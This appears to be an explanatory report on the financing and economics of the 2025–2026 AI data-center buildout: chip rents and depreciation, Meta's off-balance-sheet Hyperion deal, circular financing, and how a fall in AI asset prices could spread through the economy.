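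Rents were well above that in 2026. H100 chips on one-year contracts rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, finance chief Colette Kress said that rents had risen 20% since the start of the year for the H100 and almost 15% for the A100, a chip from 2020. She added that customers were profiting from chips "beyond the depreciable life", meaning after accountants had written their value down to zero. In October, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) found that several providers had raised their list prices, reversing the declines of 2025.

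The longest comparison covers 75 providers. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives these median rents per chip:

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |
| 2020–2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |

The mix of providers and models changed between the two dates, so small differences mean little. But these rents are hard to reconcile with the claim that chips are worthless after two or three years. Providers still earn money from A100s six years after their release, and customers still rent chips from before 2020, although their rents have fallen by 40%.

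However, these rents come from a shortage, when customers who can't get new chips pay more for old ones, so they are a poor guide to rents in a glut. If H100 rents fell by 89%, as the price of the Los Angeles–New York link did, they would drop from $2.35 to about 26 cents. That would still cover the electricity, so many owners would probably keep their chips running. Users would get very cheap computing power, but the owners would earn almost nothing towards the purchase price.

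The shortage of electricity could also shorten the chips' useful life. On the call where Kress praised how long old chips stay useful, she said that Nvidia's next system would bring in up to ten times as much revenue per data center as the current one. If that sales claim is even partly true, an owner with a limited power supply should replace old chips as soon as new ones arrive, even if the old ones still cover their costs. In a bust, when power is plentiful and money is scarce, owners would have more reason to keep old chips.

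### The IMF's obsolescence scenario

In its April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculated how shorter asset lifetimes would affect the hyperscalers. It divided the value of ten companies' property and equipment by the amount they write off each year, which gave an average life of about seven years. The IMF warned that the most advanced chips, a major part of the cost, could become obsolete within two years.

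In the scenario, the average life of all the companies' property and equipment drops from seven years to three, and their combined operating profit falls by more than 9 percentage points of revenue. Most of that fall comes from faster write-offs. The property and equipment is worth 46% of the companies' yearly revenue, so writing it off over seven years costs 6.6% of revenue a year, and writing it off over three costs 15.3%. If it were worth a full year's revenue, the same change would eliminate their operating profit.

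The companies would also have to replace their equipment more often. If they borrowed all the extra money, their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The yearly cost of insuring that debt against default, which ranges from 0.2% to 1.6% across the companies, would rise by about 0.6 percentage points.

An average life of three years fits the IMF's warning about chips, though it seems extreme for property that includes buildings. In the $100 billion example, the company writes off $12 billion a year on chips and $1.6 billion on buildings and power, which gives an average life of 7.4 years, close to the IMF's seven. For the average to fall to three years with the buildings unchanged, the chips would have to last just under two. Rents in 2026 suggest that chips last much longer, so the scenario is better read as a stress test than as a forecast.

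The IMF considers obsolescence mainly a business risk for the hyperscalers, with little immediate danger to the financial system. But the scenario does not include a fall in demand for AI. If demand fell while the equipment was aging quickly, revenue would also shrink, and the companies might not replace the chips.

### Power and buildings

The reply to Wray is that chips are the least durable part of the buildout, and a site with a working grid connection could stay valuable for decades. The IMF reports that new connections take two to seven years, so a buyer of a bankrupt data center could avoid years of waiting. The buyer could install the latest chips and might get far more computing from the same electricity supply.

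Grid connections could become less scarce in a bust, though. If companies canceled data centers everywhere, the queue for connections would get shorter, and a connection that had saved a buyer five years of waiting might save only one. New power stations and lines near a city can serve homes, factories and electric cars, but a gas plant built for a single remote data center has few other customers. The data center is hard to use for anything else because much of its cost is in cooling and electrical systems. The next generation of chips may also need different cooling.

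Power capacity is the part of the AI buildout most like railways and fiber. But buildings and power together make up at most 40% of the spending in the example, and the table already counts them at full value, even in the scenario where chips last only three years. Adding value to the $35 billion for their long life would count that value twice.

### Models, methods and skilled people

The table leaves out knowledge. Researchers use chips to find out what works, and anything valuable they learn from a training run remains even if the chips are worth nothing five years later.

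A trained model never wears out and costs almost nothing to copy. Published models would survive even if every lab went bankrupt, and anyone with enough chips could keep using them. Creditors could sell a bankrupt lab's private models, but buyers might not pay much, because newer models quickly overtake old ones. Published methods last longer than any particular model. Secret methods survive mainly through the people who know them, who can take another job or start a company.

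Skills from an earlier boom have sometimes been very useful later. In the 1890s, about 400 bicycle companies in and around Birmingham sold shares to the public, and three quarters of them were bankrupt about a year later, Quinn told The Hustle, which credits the boom with laying the foundation for the car industry. Railway engineers had trouble finding work after the boom of the 1830s, and the president of their professional institution advised students to prepare for jobs abroad. But by autumn 1845, desperate promoters were waking engineering students at night to offer them work.

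Knowledge also tends to spread beyond the people who pay for it. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going to everyone else. If AI is similar, it could be a terrible investment and still be very good for society. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy, so it doesn't measure what society gets from an extra dollar in a boom, when several labs may be spending money to learn the same thing.

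In the $100 billion example, $32 billion in buildings and power is left after five years, so $68 billion is gone. If customers got $40 billion worth of services from the chips in that time, after running costs, the knowledge gained would have to be worth $28 billion for the investment to break even. That can't include the value of knowledge the world would soon have had anyway. If researchers would have made the same discovery two years later with better and cheaper chips, the boom's only contribution is the value of having it two years earlier.

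The argument that AI spending leaves lasting knowledge is strongest for research and early training runs, where a result can change what everyone does next. It is weaker for the many chips used to answer customers' questions, which are useful while they run but leave little behind. In either case, most of the value that outlasts the chips goes to users, rivals and former employees, so it won't help a data center's owner repay a loan.

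## How expected AI demand is turned into debt

Lenders finance a data center because a tenant has promised to rent it. The site alone is poor security for a loan, because a half-built campus has no customers and few buyers will want it if demand for AI disappoints. A lease from a large technology company is much better security. The company signs the lease because it expects people to pay for AI. The loan therefore depends on that forecast, but it has to be repaid even if the forecast is wrong.

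Large technology companies used to need little of this borrowing because they could build with cash from advertising, software and cloud services. In January, BIS (2026) expected AI investment to outgrow that cash and push companies into debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets). Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Advanced computing made up about 31% of the debt issued in 2026 by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023.

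Much of this debt consists of bonds, which are loans divided into pieces that investors can trade. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) gives a smaller figure, over $300 billion for the year, but it covers only bonds from the largest cloud companies. The Fed also put total public debt outstanding for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. Nobody has a reliable total that includes private credit.

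### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana shows how a forecast of AI demand leads to borrowing. Meta wanted a site with about 2 gigawatts of power. The buildings, power, cooling and network connections would cost about $27 billion, not including the chips. If Meta, like Alphabet, spends 60% of the total on servers, the chips would cost roughly another $40 billion.

Meta formed a joint venture in October 2025 with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, instead of borrowing the $27 billion itself. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and each agreed to pay its share of the building costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The Asset reported that Meta contributed the land and the work it had already done, Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out $3 billion when the deal closed.

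Nearly all of the outside money is debt. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and only about $2.5 billion of equity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025). The borrower is Beignet Investor, a company that exists only to finance this project. It sold its bonds privately to PIMCO and a few other investors, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025). BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them.

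Meta's rent repays the lenders. According to *Study*, from the investment blog findvalue23, Meta will rent the campus from June 2029 for five four-year periods. It must pay even if construction is late, though it gets credits that it can recover gradually, and it covers any costs above 105% of the budget.

A rough calculation shows why the lenders needed more than this. Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion at a yield of 6.58%. Repaying that in equal yearly amounts over the 20 years of possible leases would take about $2.5 billion a year, ignoring interest before 2029. Meta could leave when the first four-year lease ends in 2033. By then it would have paid about $10 billion, and Beignet would still owe about $24 billion.

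To protect the lenders, Meta gave a residual value guarantee, a promise that the campus will still be worth a certain amount if Meta leaves. The guarantee is capped at $28 billion. Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, the guaranteed value matches the $24 billion debt, and a buyer would pay only $10 billion for the campus. Meta would then owe the other $14 billion.

The lenders are therefore betting mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and much less on demand for AI in Louisiana. S&P Global Ratings gave the bonds an A+ because of Meta's backing (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*). Yet the yield was close to what much riskier "junk" borrowers pay (Fortune, 2025). Investors may have wanted a higher yield because the bonds are hard to resell, have only one rating and take a lot of work to understand. Each additional percentage point of interest costs the project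 about $273 million a year.

### Why Hyperion's debt is not on Meta's books

Meta pays the rent, guarantees the value and manages the property, but it doesn't report Beignet's $27.3 billion as its own debt. Several accounting rules make this possible.

American rules require a company to include a venture's debt in its own accounts if the company directs the decisions that most affect the venture's results and has a significant stake in the venture's gains or losses. Meta concluded that it doesn't have to include Hyperion's debt. Its auditor, EY, accepted that conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgements that auditors found especially difficult. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) argues that Meta's choice is hard to reconcile with the risk investors thought they were taking when they bought the bonds.

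A company records a lease as a liability only once it can use the building, and it normally counts only the years it is committed or reasonably certain to stay. In the example, Hyperion's rent would come to about $10 billion for the first four years and $50 billion for all 20. A company records a guarantee as a liability only if it will probably have to pay more than it has already recorded. Meta says in its accounts that payments on the Hyperion guarantee "are not probable", so it has recorded no liability for it.

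Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) call promises like these "debt-like in economic terms". Lichtenberg compares them to the investment vehicles that Citigroup kept off its books before the 2008 crisis. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of the vehicles' assets onto its own balance sheet to prevent forced sales. The comparison is fair in that both involve hidden obligations, but Citigroup's vehicles depended on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew within months. Hyperion's bondholders cannot withdraw their funding that way, so a loss of confidence would lower the price of their bonds long before it stopped construction.

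Capacity reports that Meta's later $12 billion bond for a data center in El Paso revealed a rise in borrowing costs for vehicles that keep debt off a company's own books. Oracle has kept more of its debt on its own books, where rating agencies can see it and have treated it as a reason for concern. Borrowing through ordinary bonds has also become more expensive for the hyperscalers because they have issued so many. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament in November that this had happened with bonds in both dollars and euros.

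### What is in the $3 trillion

Hyperion is a small part of the total. The Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt, compared with about $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets.

More than $1 trillion of the commitments are leases that have not begun, mostly because the buildings aren't ready. The other $2 trillion consists of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, in which a buyer promises to pay for a fixed amount of something, such as chips or electricity, even if it turns out not to need it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, an investment newsletter, rebuilt the total from the companies' own filings and came to $3.18 trillion:

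| Commitment | Total | Largest company |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1,140bn | Microsoft, $329bn |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1,930bn | Alphabet, $707bn |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115bn | Alphabet, $51bn |

Not all of it is for AI. Alphabet's $707 billion, for instance, includes contracts for content. Still, the result is close enough to the Fed's to show that most of the money will pay for things the seven companies have ordered for themselves. Guarantees of other companies' debts are only about 4% of the total.

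But guarantees have been growing fast. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia pays if OpenAI goes bankrupt or stops paying, and the maximum falls over 20 years. This deal nearly doubled total guarantees, to $220 billion.

Chip makers also guarantee the value of the chips themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Suppose a small cloud company borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of chips, and the chip maker guarantees that they will be worth at least $30 million after three years. The lender then needs the cloud company to repay only $50 million by that date, because the chips and the guarantee will cover the other $30 million. If the chips are worth $10 million, the chip maker pays $20 million.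 It would owe such payments when used chips sell for low prices, which is likely to be when its sales of new chips are also weak.

### Why the ECB counts $4 trillion

The ECB's count, published in the same month as the Fed's, came to more than $4 trillion as of mid-2026. It covers the same seven companies plus Anthropic. In a securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Adding that to the newsletter's $3.18 trillion gives $4.07 trillion, so Anthropic could explain nearly the whole difference. The match may be partly luck, since Lichtenberg notes that the two central banks also used different methods.

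Counts from earlier in the year are lower. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's found $969 billion of future data center rent at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Leases that had not begun made up $662 billion of this, slightly more than the companies' entire debt by Moody's measure. Moody's covered fewer companies than the later totals and left out the purchase contracts that dominate them.

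Including Anthropic makes the ECB's total more complete but counts some business twice. Amazon and Alphabet supply computing power to Anthropic. The total includes both Anthropic's commitment to buy that computing power and the supplier's commitments to buy chips and lease buildings to provide it. Each company could get into trouble over its own commitments, but the same payments from Anthropic's customers would be enough to cover both.

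### A commitment is not an expected loss

None of these totals is an estimate of what companies or their lenders will lose. The Fed warns that the figures are undiscounted, so they include rent due in 20 years at its full value. In the Hyperion example, 20 payments of $2.5 billion add up to $50 billion, but discounted at the bonds' interest rate, they are worth $27.3 billion when the lease starts. Comparing the $50 billion with a company's ordinary debt would make the obligation look almost twice as large as it is.

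Companies also get capacity for the money they commit. If a company has promised to pay $100 billion for capacity, and there is a 20% chance that weak demand will leave it worth only $40 billion, the expected loss is 0.2 × $60 billion, or $12 billion. The guarantees are maximums, and companies owe money on them only if something else goes wrong first. Meta's maximum exposure on the Hyperion campus is the rent plus the guarantee.

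The $12 billion is an average, however, and a shortfall in AI demand would cause losses on most of these contracts at once. A company with ten unrelated $100 billion contracts could reasonably plan for losses of around $120 billion. If all ten depend on demand for AI, the company has an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing $600 billion.

The totals can also be too low. Moody's has warned that short initial leases and value guarantees can hide part of what a company will have to pay. Both central banks' samples exclude OpenAI, other private labs and most data center developers. The leases will also become liabilities when the buildings open, so a company that looks lightly indebted in 2026 may report far more debt by the end of the decade, even if everything goes to plan.

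### How one forecast supports several companies' sales

Each promise in the chain gives the next company a reason to invest. Imagine a lab that expects its customers to spend $100 billion on AI over the next five years:

| Who relies on the forecast | What it does |
|---|---|
| Lab | Promises a cloud company $70bn for computing power |
| Cloud company | Reports the $70bn as future sales, orders $35bn of chips and leases a data center for $15bn |
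| Chip maker | Reports $35bn of revenue as it delivers the chips, and orders $10bn of parts |
| Data center owner | Borrows $12bn against the lease |

The promises to suppliers and landlords add up to $130 billion, and the owner has also borrowed $12 billion. Everyone in the table is owed money under a contract except the lab, whose customers haven't promised anything. If they spend only $50 billion, the lab is $20 billion short of what it owes the cloud company, even if it has no other costs. Investors can cover the shortfall for a while. If they don't, the cloud company must decide whether to pay for a data center that has lost its main user.

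Adding up sales along the supply chain exaggerates how much people are spending on AI, because several companies earn revenue from the same final customer. This overlap is normal in other industries too. A baker's sales include the price of the flour, and the miller's sales include the price of the wheat. Chip sales are a particularly poor measure of spending on AI because they happen at the start, when the lab's customers may have paid for very little.

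Circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier, makes the sales figures harder to interpret. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends it on computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back as revenue. If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the chip maker reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion, although no money has entered the circle from outside.

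In effect, the chip maker has paid for shares in the lab with chips that cost it $2.5 billion. If the lab fails, the chip maker writes off $10 billion of shares after reporting $7.5 billion of profit, so it is $2.5 billion worse off, a modest loss for a rich company. But if another customer would have paid cash for the same chips, the deal has cost it the full $10 billion. Shareholders who paid more for the chip maker's shares because they took the $7.5 billion as evidence of demand could lose much more.

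The ECB's economists object to these deals because a company's own financing decisions help create the demand it reports. Rising valuations can also add to profits. If a cloud company owns 10% of a lab, and new investors raise the lab's value from $300 billion to $500 billion, the cloud company can report a $20 billion gain without receiving any cash. Alphabet and Amazon have recorded such gains on their stakes in Anthropic.

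Suppliers of expensive machines have long financed their customers, and this can be sensible. A chip maker may know more about a lab's prospects than a bank does, and the lab gets computing power that it can use to earn real revenue. But outsiders can't tell how much of the demand would remain if the suppliers stopped paying for it. Vice-President Boris Vujčić raises this problem in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), and in late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

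### What $1 trillion of equipment has to earn

Money from outside the circle eventually has to cover the cost of the equipment. The five largest hyperscalers are spending over $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026, by BIS's estimate, so $1 trillion is a convenient amount to test. If equipment costs K, lasts n years and has to earn a return of r, the cash it must bring in each year is:

yearly cash = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

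For $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years, with a required return of 10%, this comes to about $264 billion a year. In the first year, $100 billion of that is the return on the original trillion and $164 billion pays back part of the cost. The return in the second year is smaller, because investors have only $836 billion still at stake, and by the end of the fifth year they have recovered everything. (Wang and Chen's simpler test gives $300 billion, because it charges a return on the full original cost every year.)

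Customers have to pay more than this, since some of their money goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. If half of each dollar of revenue is left after those costs, a 50% cash margin, the equipment needs $528 billion of revenue a year. The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts:

| Useful life | Cash needed per year | Revenue at a 50% margin | Revenue at a 70% margin |
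|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402bn | $804bn | $574bn |
| 5 years | $264bn | $528bn | $377bn |
| 10 years | $163bn | $325bn | $232bn |

A real data center contains both short-lived chips and long-lived buildings. If $600 billion goes to chips and servers that last five years and $400 billion to buildings and power equipment that last 25, the cash needed falls to about $202 billion a year. The revenue needed to generate that cash at a 50% margin falls to about $405 billion a year.

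The timing of the cash also matters. If five-year equipment earns nothing for its first two years, it must generate $487 billion in each of the remaining three, almost twice as much as before. If the cash doubles every year, it can start at $48 billion but must reach $763 billion in the fifth year. A company that borrows against expected rapid growth therefore needs most of that growth to happen before its chips wear out.

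### Will the revenue arrive?

In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), the economist Servaas Storm argued that adding data centers and chips was producing rapidly diminishing returns and that the current kind of language model was near its peak. He also argued that the American economy was in a speculative bubble that was about to burst. If he is right about the technology, the gap in the sums above can't close. Labs would keep spending more on computing to produce models that were hardly better, and customers would have no reason to pay much more for them.

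That part of his argument has not held up well. Models improved quickly in 2026, and customers paid for better models. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its November filing. The latest quarter's revenue equals $68 billion a year, while Goswami put the AI revenue of four hyperscalers at about $35 billion for 2024 and 2025 combined.

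The filing also eases some of the worry about circular deals. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of its revenue, so its customers paid for nearly all of its running costs, including the computing power it rented. If those customers are mostly independent businesses and people, much of the money Anthropic passes on to cloud companies comes from real buyers. The same may not be true of other labs.

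Still, $68 billion is far below $528 billion, and whether the gap closes in time depends on the growth rate. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, Anthropic alone would reach a yearly rate of $528 billion in about 16 months. At 10% a quarter, which would be very fast in most industries, it would take more than five years. By then, equipment bought in 2026 with a five-year life would be due for replacement.

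Other revenue narrows the gap. OpenAI, Google and many smaller companies also sell AI, and companies like Meta use it to make their advertising more profitable, though their accounts don't record that gain as AI revenue. The total is hard to calculate because labs pay cloud companies partly with money from their own customers, so adding both sets of sales counts some money twice. The cash that owners need each year is also rising because the hyperscalers are still building. Each additional $1 trillion of equipment with a five-year life adds $264 billion to that annual amount.

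Storm could also be right about the returns even if the criticism of the models is wrong. Competition between similar models could keep prices so low that the equipment fails to earn 10%, even if usage grows enormously. Anthropic blamed its small loss, which followed a quarter with an operating profit, mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Suppliers were able to take much of the money even though demand was so strong.

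A lab can avoid expensive short-term contracts by signing long ones, but then it owes the money for years. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If revenue keeps multiplying, the commitments will look like a shrewd purchase of scarce capacity. If growth slows to an ordinary pace, Anthropic will have to raise the money from investors, renegotiate, or default on its contracts with companies that have already borrowed against them.

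## How a fall in asset prices reaches the wider economy

When AI shares or data center loans lose value, their owners take the first losses. The losses affect everyone else only if the owners react. Households may spend less, companies may cancel projects, lenders may refuse to renew loans, and funds may have to sell other assets. These reactions can take anywhere from hours to years.

### Households spend less

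The wealth effect is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what households own. After a crash, a couple near retirement may put off buying a car because their savings have shrunk, even though their income is the same. Most people wait to see whether prices recover, so the full effect takes a year or two. A quick rebound can stop it, and a rise in other wealth, such as housing, can offset it.

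Each dollar of stock market wealth gained or lost has a small effect on spending. In January 2000 Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, said that perhaps three to four cents of each extra dollar of this wealth eventually went into spending. This is hard to test with national totals, because good economic news raises both share prices and spending. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek compared parts of the United States where people own many shares with parts where they own few. When the market rose, employment and pay grew faster in the places with more shares. The growth was in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, while employment in industries that sell to the whole country did not respond. The researchers concluded that a one-dollar change in share wealth changes yearly spending by 3.2 cents.

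If American households lost $20 trillion in wealth and cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $600 billion a year, or about 1.9% of the roughly $32 trillion US output. At 4 cents, it would fall by $800 billion, or 2.5%.

In The Economist in October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and former deputy head of the IMF, estimated that a crash of dot-com size would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth, equal to about 70% of a year's output. She expected it to lower the growth of consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Her figures imply a wealth effect of about 3.5 cents less spending for each dollar of wealth lost.

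A given percentage fall in share prices also matters more than it used to. According to BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the value of shares relative to income has more than doubled since 2010. American consumers account for almost 20% of world GDP, as Struta points out, so a cut in their spending would also affect companies in other countries.

The $600 billion estimate may still be too high. If people take a year or two to raise their spending after a gain, they have less to cut when a very recent gain disappears. The estimate may also be too low, because the 3.2-cent figure comes from ordinary market movements, and a crash that makes people fear for their jobs could lead them to save much more.

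### Companies cancel investment

Investment can fall sharply even while demand for AI is growing. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips and replaces 20,000 of them a year. If demand grows by 40%, it buys 60,000 chips. If demand grows by only 10%, it buys 30,000. In the second case, its suppliers get half as many orders even though its customers are using more computing power than before.

A cut in AI spending can begin as soon as a company announces new spending plans, usually with its quarterly results. Orders for chips can shrink within months, but builders usually finish data centers that are nearly complete, and some contracts require the buyer to pay anyway. Spending would therefore probably take a year or more to fall. It may not fall if computing power is scarce or if a rich company is willing to build through a downturn. The most vulnerable companies may be the engineering and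 construction contractors, whose finances BIS describes as comparatively weak.

How much the United States would lose depends on where the equipment comes from. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import. BIS cites estimates that AI investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in 2025. Estimates that subtract imports are much lower. In early 2026 the research firm MRB Partners put the contribution at 0.4–0.5 points for the first three quarters of 2025, while Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, called it "basically zero".

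A rough calculation for 2026 gives a similar result. The four biggest builders plan about $730 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $250 billion in 2024. That is an average increase of $240 billion a year, or about 0.75% of US output. If half of the increase goes on imports, AI adds around 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. This estimate includes some spending abroad and some unrelated to AI, but excludes all other companies. AI would stop adding to growth if the builders' spending levelled off.

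If the four companies halved their spending, they would spend $365 billion less. If half of that would have gone to imports, American producers would lose about $183 billion in sales, or 0.6% of US output. The loss would be 0.3% if the imported share were 70%, and 0.8% if it were 30%. Chips and servers make up more than half the cost of a data center, and most of them come from abroad, but American workers do most of the construction and electrical work.

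Households also buy imports, so not all of the $600 billion they stop spending would have gone to American producers. If 15% of it would have gone on imports, the first estimate looks like this:

| | Fall in spending | Fall in US production | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $600bn | $510bn | 1.6% |
| AI capital spending | $365bn | $183bn | 0.6% |
| Total | $965bn | $693bn | 2.2% |

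The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A loss of 2.2% in a single year would wipe out almost all of that growth. Spread over two years, the loss would leave growth of a little over 1% a year, which is weak but not usually a recession.

The table leaves out the further drop in spending by people who lose their jobs. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculated that a 20% change in share prices changes total hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years if the central bank does nothing. If falls in share prices have as large an effect as rises, a 20% fall would reduce hours worked by the equivalent of about 1.1 million American jobs.

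### Lenders pull back

A fall in share prices makes lenders question whether companies can repay their debts. BIS shows that when American shares fall, companies usually have to pay more to borrow, and risky companies are affected most. Share and bond prices rarely fall very sharply at the same time, but they did in the 2008 crisis and in March 2020.

Suppose a company earns $9 million a year before interest and owes $100 million at 7%. It can pay the $7 million in interest. If lenders demand 10% when the loan comes due, the interest rises to $10 million, more than the company earns. It may have to cut jobs or close, although it still has the same customers. Bond prices react within hours, but companies pay the higher rate only when they need a new loan, so the damage can continue for years. Lower official interest rates can stop it, and so can banks strong enough to replace lenders who have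 withdrawn.

AI companies have quickly become important to bond investors. Hyperscalers' share of new bonds from companies with good credit ratings has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years, according to Georgieva's *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026). The Bank of England puts the share at about 8% for 2026, counting only AI-related bonds (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Investors who lose money on these bonds may also become more cautious about lending to other companies.

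Circular financing could make lenders more nervous. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, counted 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one of the AI labs involved got into trouble, its suppliers' expected revenue would fall at the same time as the value of their stakes in it and of the debt.

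Private credit could spread the problem to companies unrelated to AI. BIS reports that direct lending funds, the main lenders in this market, have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Private credit also goes to small and medium-sized companies, which provide a large share of new jobs. Some investors have already asked for their money back, and some funds have sold assets to repay them, although their contracts did not require it.

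The IMF was less worried about these withdrawals in its April stability report. It expected the effect on the financial system to be contained because only some private credit funds let investors leave early. A fund that refuses withdrawals doesn't have to sell its loans in a hurry, which protects its borrowers. But its investors can't get their money and may sell other assets instead.

### Leveraged funds have to sell

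Investors who have borrowed react fastest. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares, bought with $80 million of borrowed money and $20 million of its own, so its leverage is 5. If shares fall by 5%, it has $95 million of shares and only $15 million of its own money, and its leverage is 6.3. To get back to 5, it has to sell $20 million of shares, four times what it lost.

In general, a fund with leverage L that wants to keep it constant has to sell:

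sales = (L − 1) × loss

| Leverage | Loss on $100m of shares | Forced sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no debt) | $5m | $0 |
| 2 | $5m | $5m |
| 5 | $5m | $20m |
| 10 | $5m | $45m |

These sales push prices down further, which forces other funds to sell. Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which promise investors a multiple of each day's return, sell automatically when prices fall. A fund that promises twice the daily return on $100 million needs $200 million of exposure to the market. After a 5% fall, it has $190 million of exposure and $90 million of its investors' money. It now needs only $180 million of exposure, so it must sell $10 million that day. Dealers who have sold insurance against falling prices also often sell shares as the market falls, to limit their own losses. The IMF lists both kinds of selling as possible amplifiers of a crash.

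The Bank of England said in July 2026 that leverage in share markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Hedge funds also borrow heavily to trade government bonds, often with similar strategies in several countries. A fund that loses money on AI shares may therefore sell government bonds, which raises borrowing costs for governments and home buyers.

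Something similar happened on a small scale in France in 2026. Hedge funds reduced their leverage, which helped push up French government bond yields (the returns investors demand on the bonds), according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). This had little effect on other markets.

Government bonds have usually protected investors by rising when shares fall. The IMF finds that this protection has weakened because shocks such as wars and energy shortages raise inflation and push down the prices of both. A fund that held bonds to balance its shares may then have to sell both.

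Buyers who don't depend on borrowed money can stop the spiral if they think prices have fallen far enough, and so can a central bank. In autumn 2022, British pension funds that had used leverage had to sell government bonds quickly, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop prices from collapsing. But central banks rarely buy shares, so this remedy is better suited to a fall in bond prices than to a crash in AI shares.

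### Factories abroad lose orders

When AI spending falls, foreign suppliers bear the loss on the half that is imported, which limits the damage to the United States. Asia supplies about 60% of America's imports of AI-related products, according to BIS. If American companies cut these imports by $183 billion, Asian suppliers would lose about $110 billion in sales. An economy that produces $1 trillion a year, roughly Taiwan's size, would lose orders worth 5.5% of its output if it bore half of that loss. Its own production would fall by less, because some of the value of those orders comes from parts made elsewhere.

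The first cuts could arrive within weeks, although factories with a backlog of orders have longer to adjust. Korea's exports were more than 80% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The export boom has hidden weak consumer spending in Asia, which a fall in orders would reveal. The boom has also helped these countries cope with the energy crisis caused by the war in Iran.

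When American companies cut their technology spending in 2001, Taiwan and Singapore both went into recession. This time, demand from China could help, because Chinese companies might keep buying after American ones stop. The United States and China together account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach.

Foreigners also own many American shares. Gopinath estimated that they would lose more than $15 trillion, about 20% of the rest of the world's yearly output, in a crash the size of the dot-com crash. American companies make up about 64% of the value of a leading global share index, so even people who spread their investments across the world depend on them. If the dollar also fell, foreign owners would lose more in their own currencies, and Asian exports would become more expensive for Americans.

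### When bubbles run on credit

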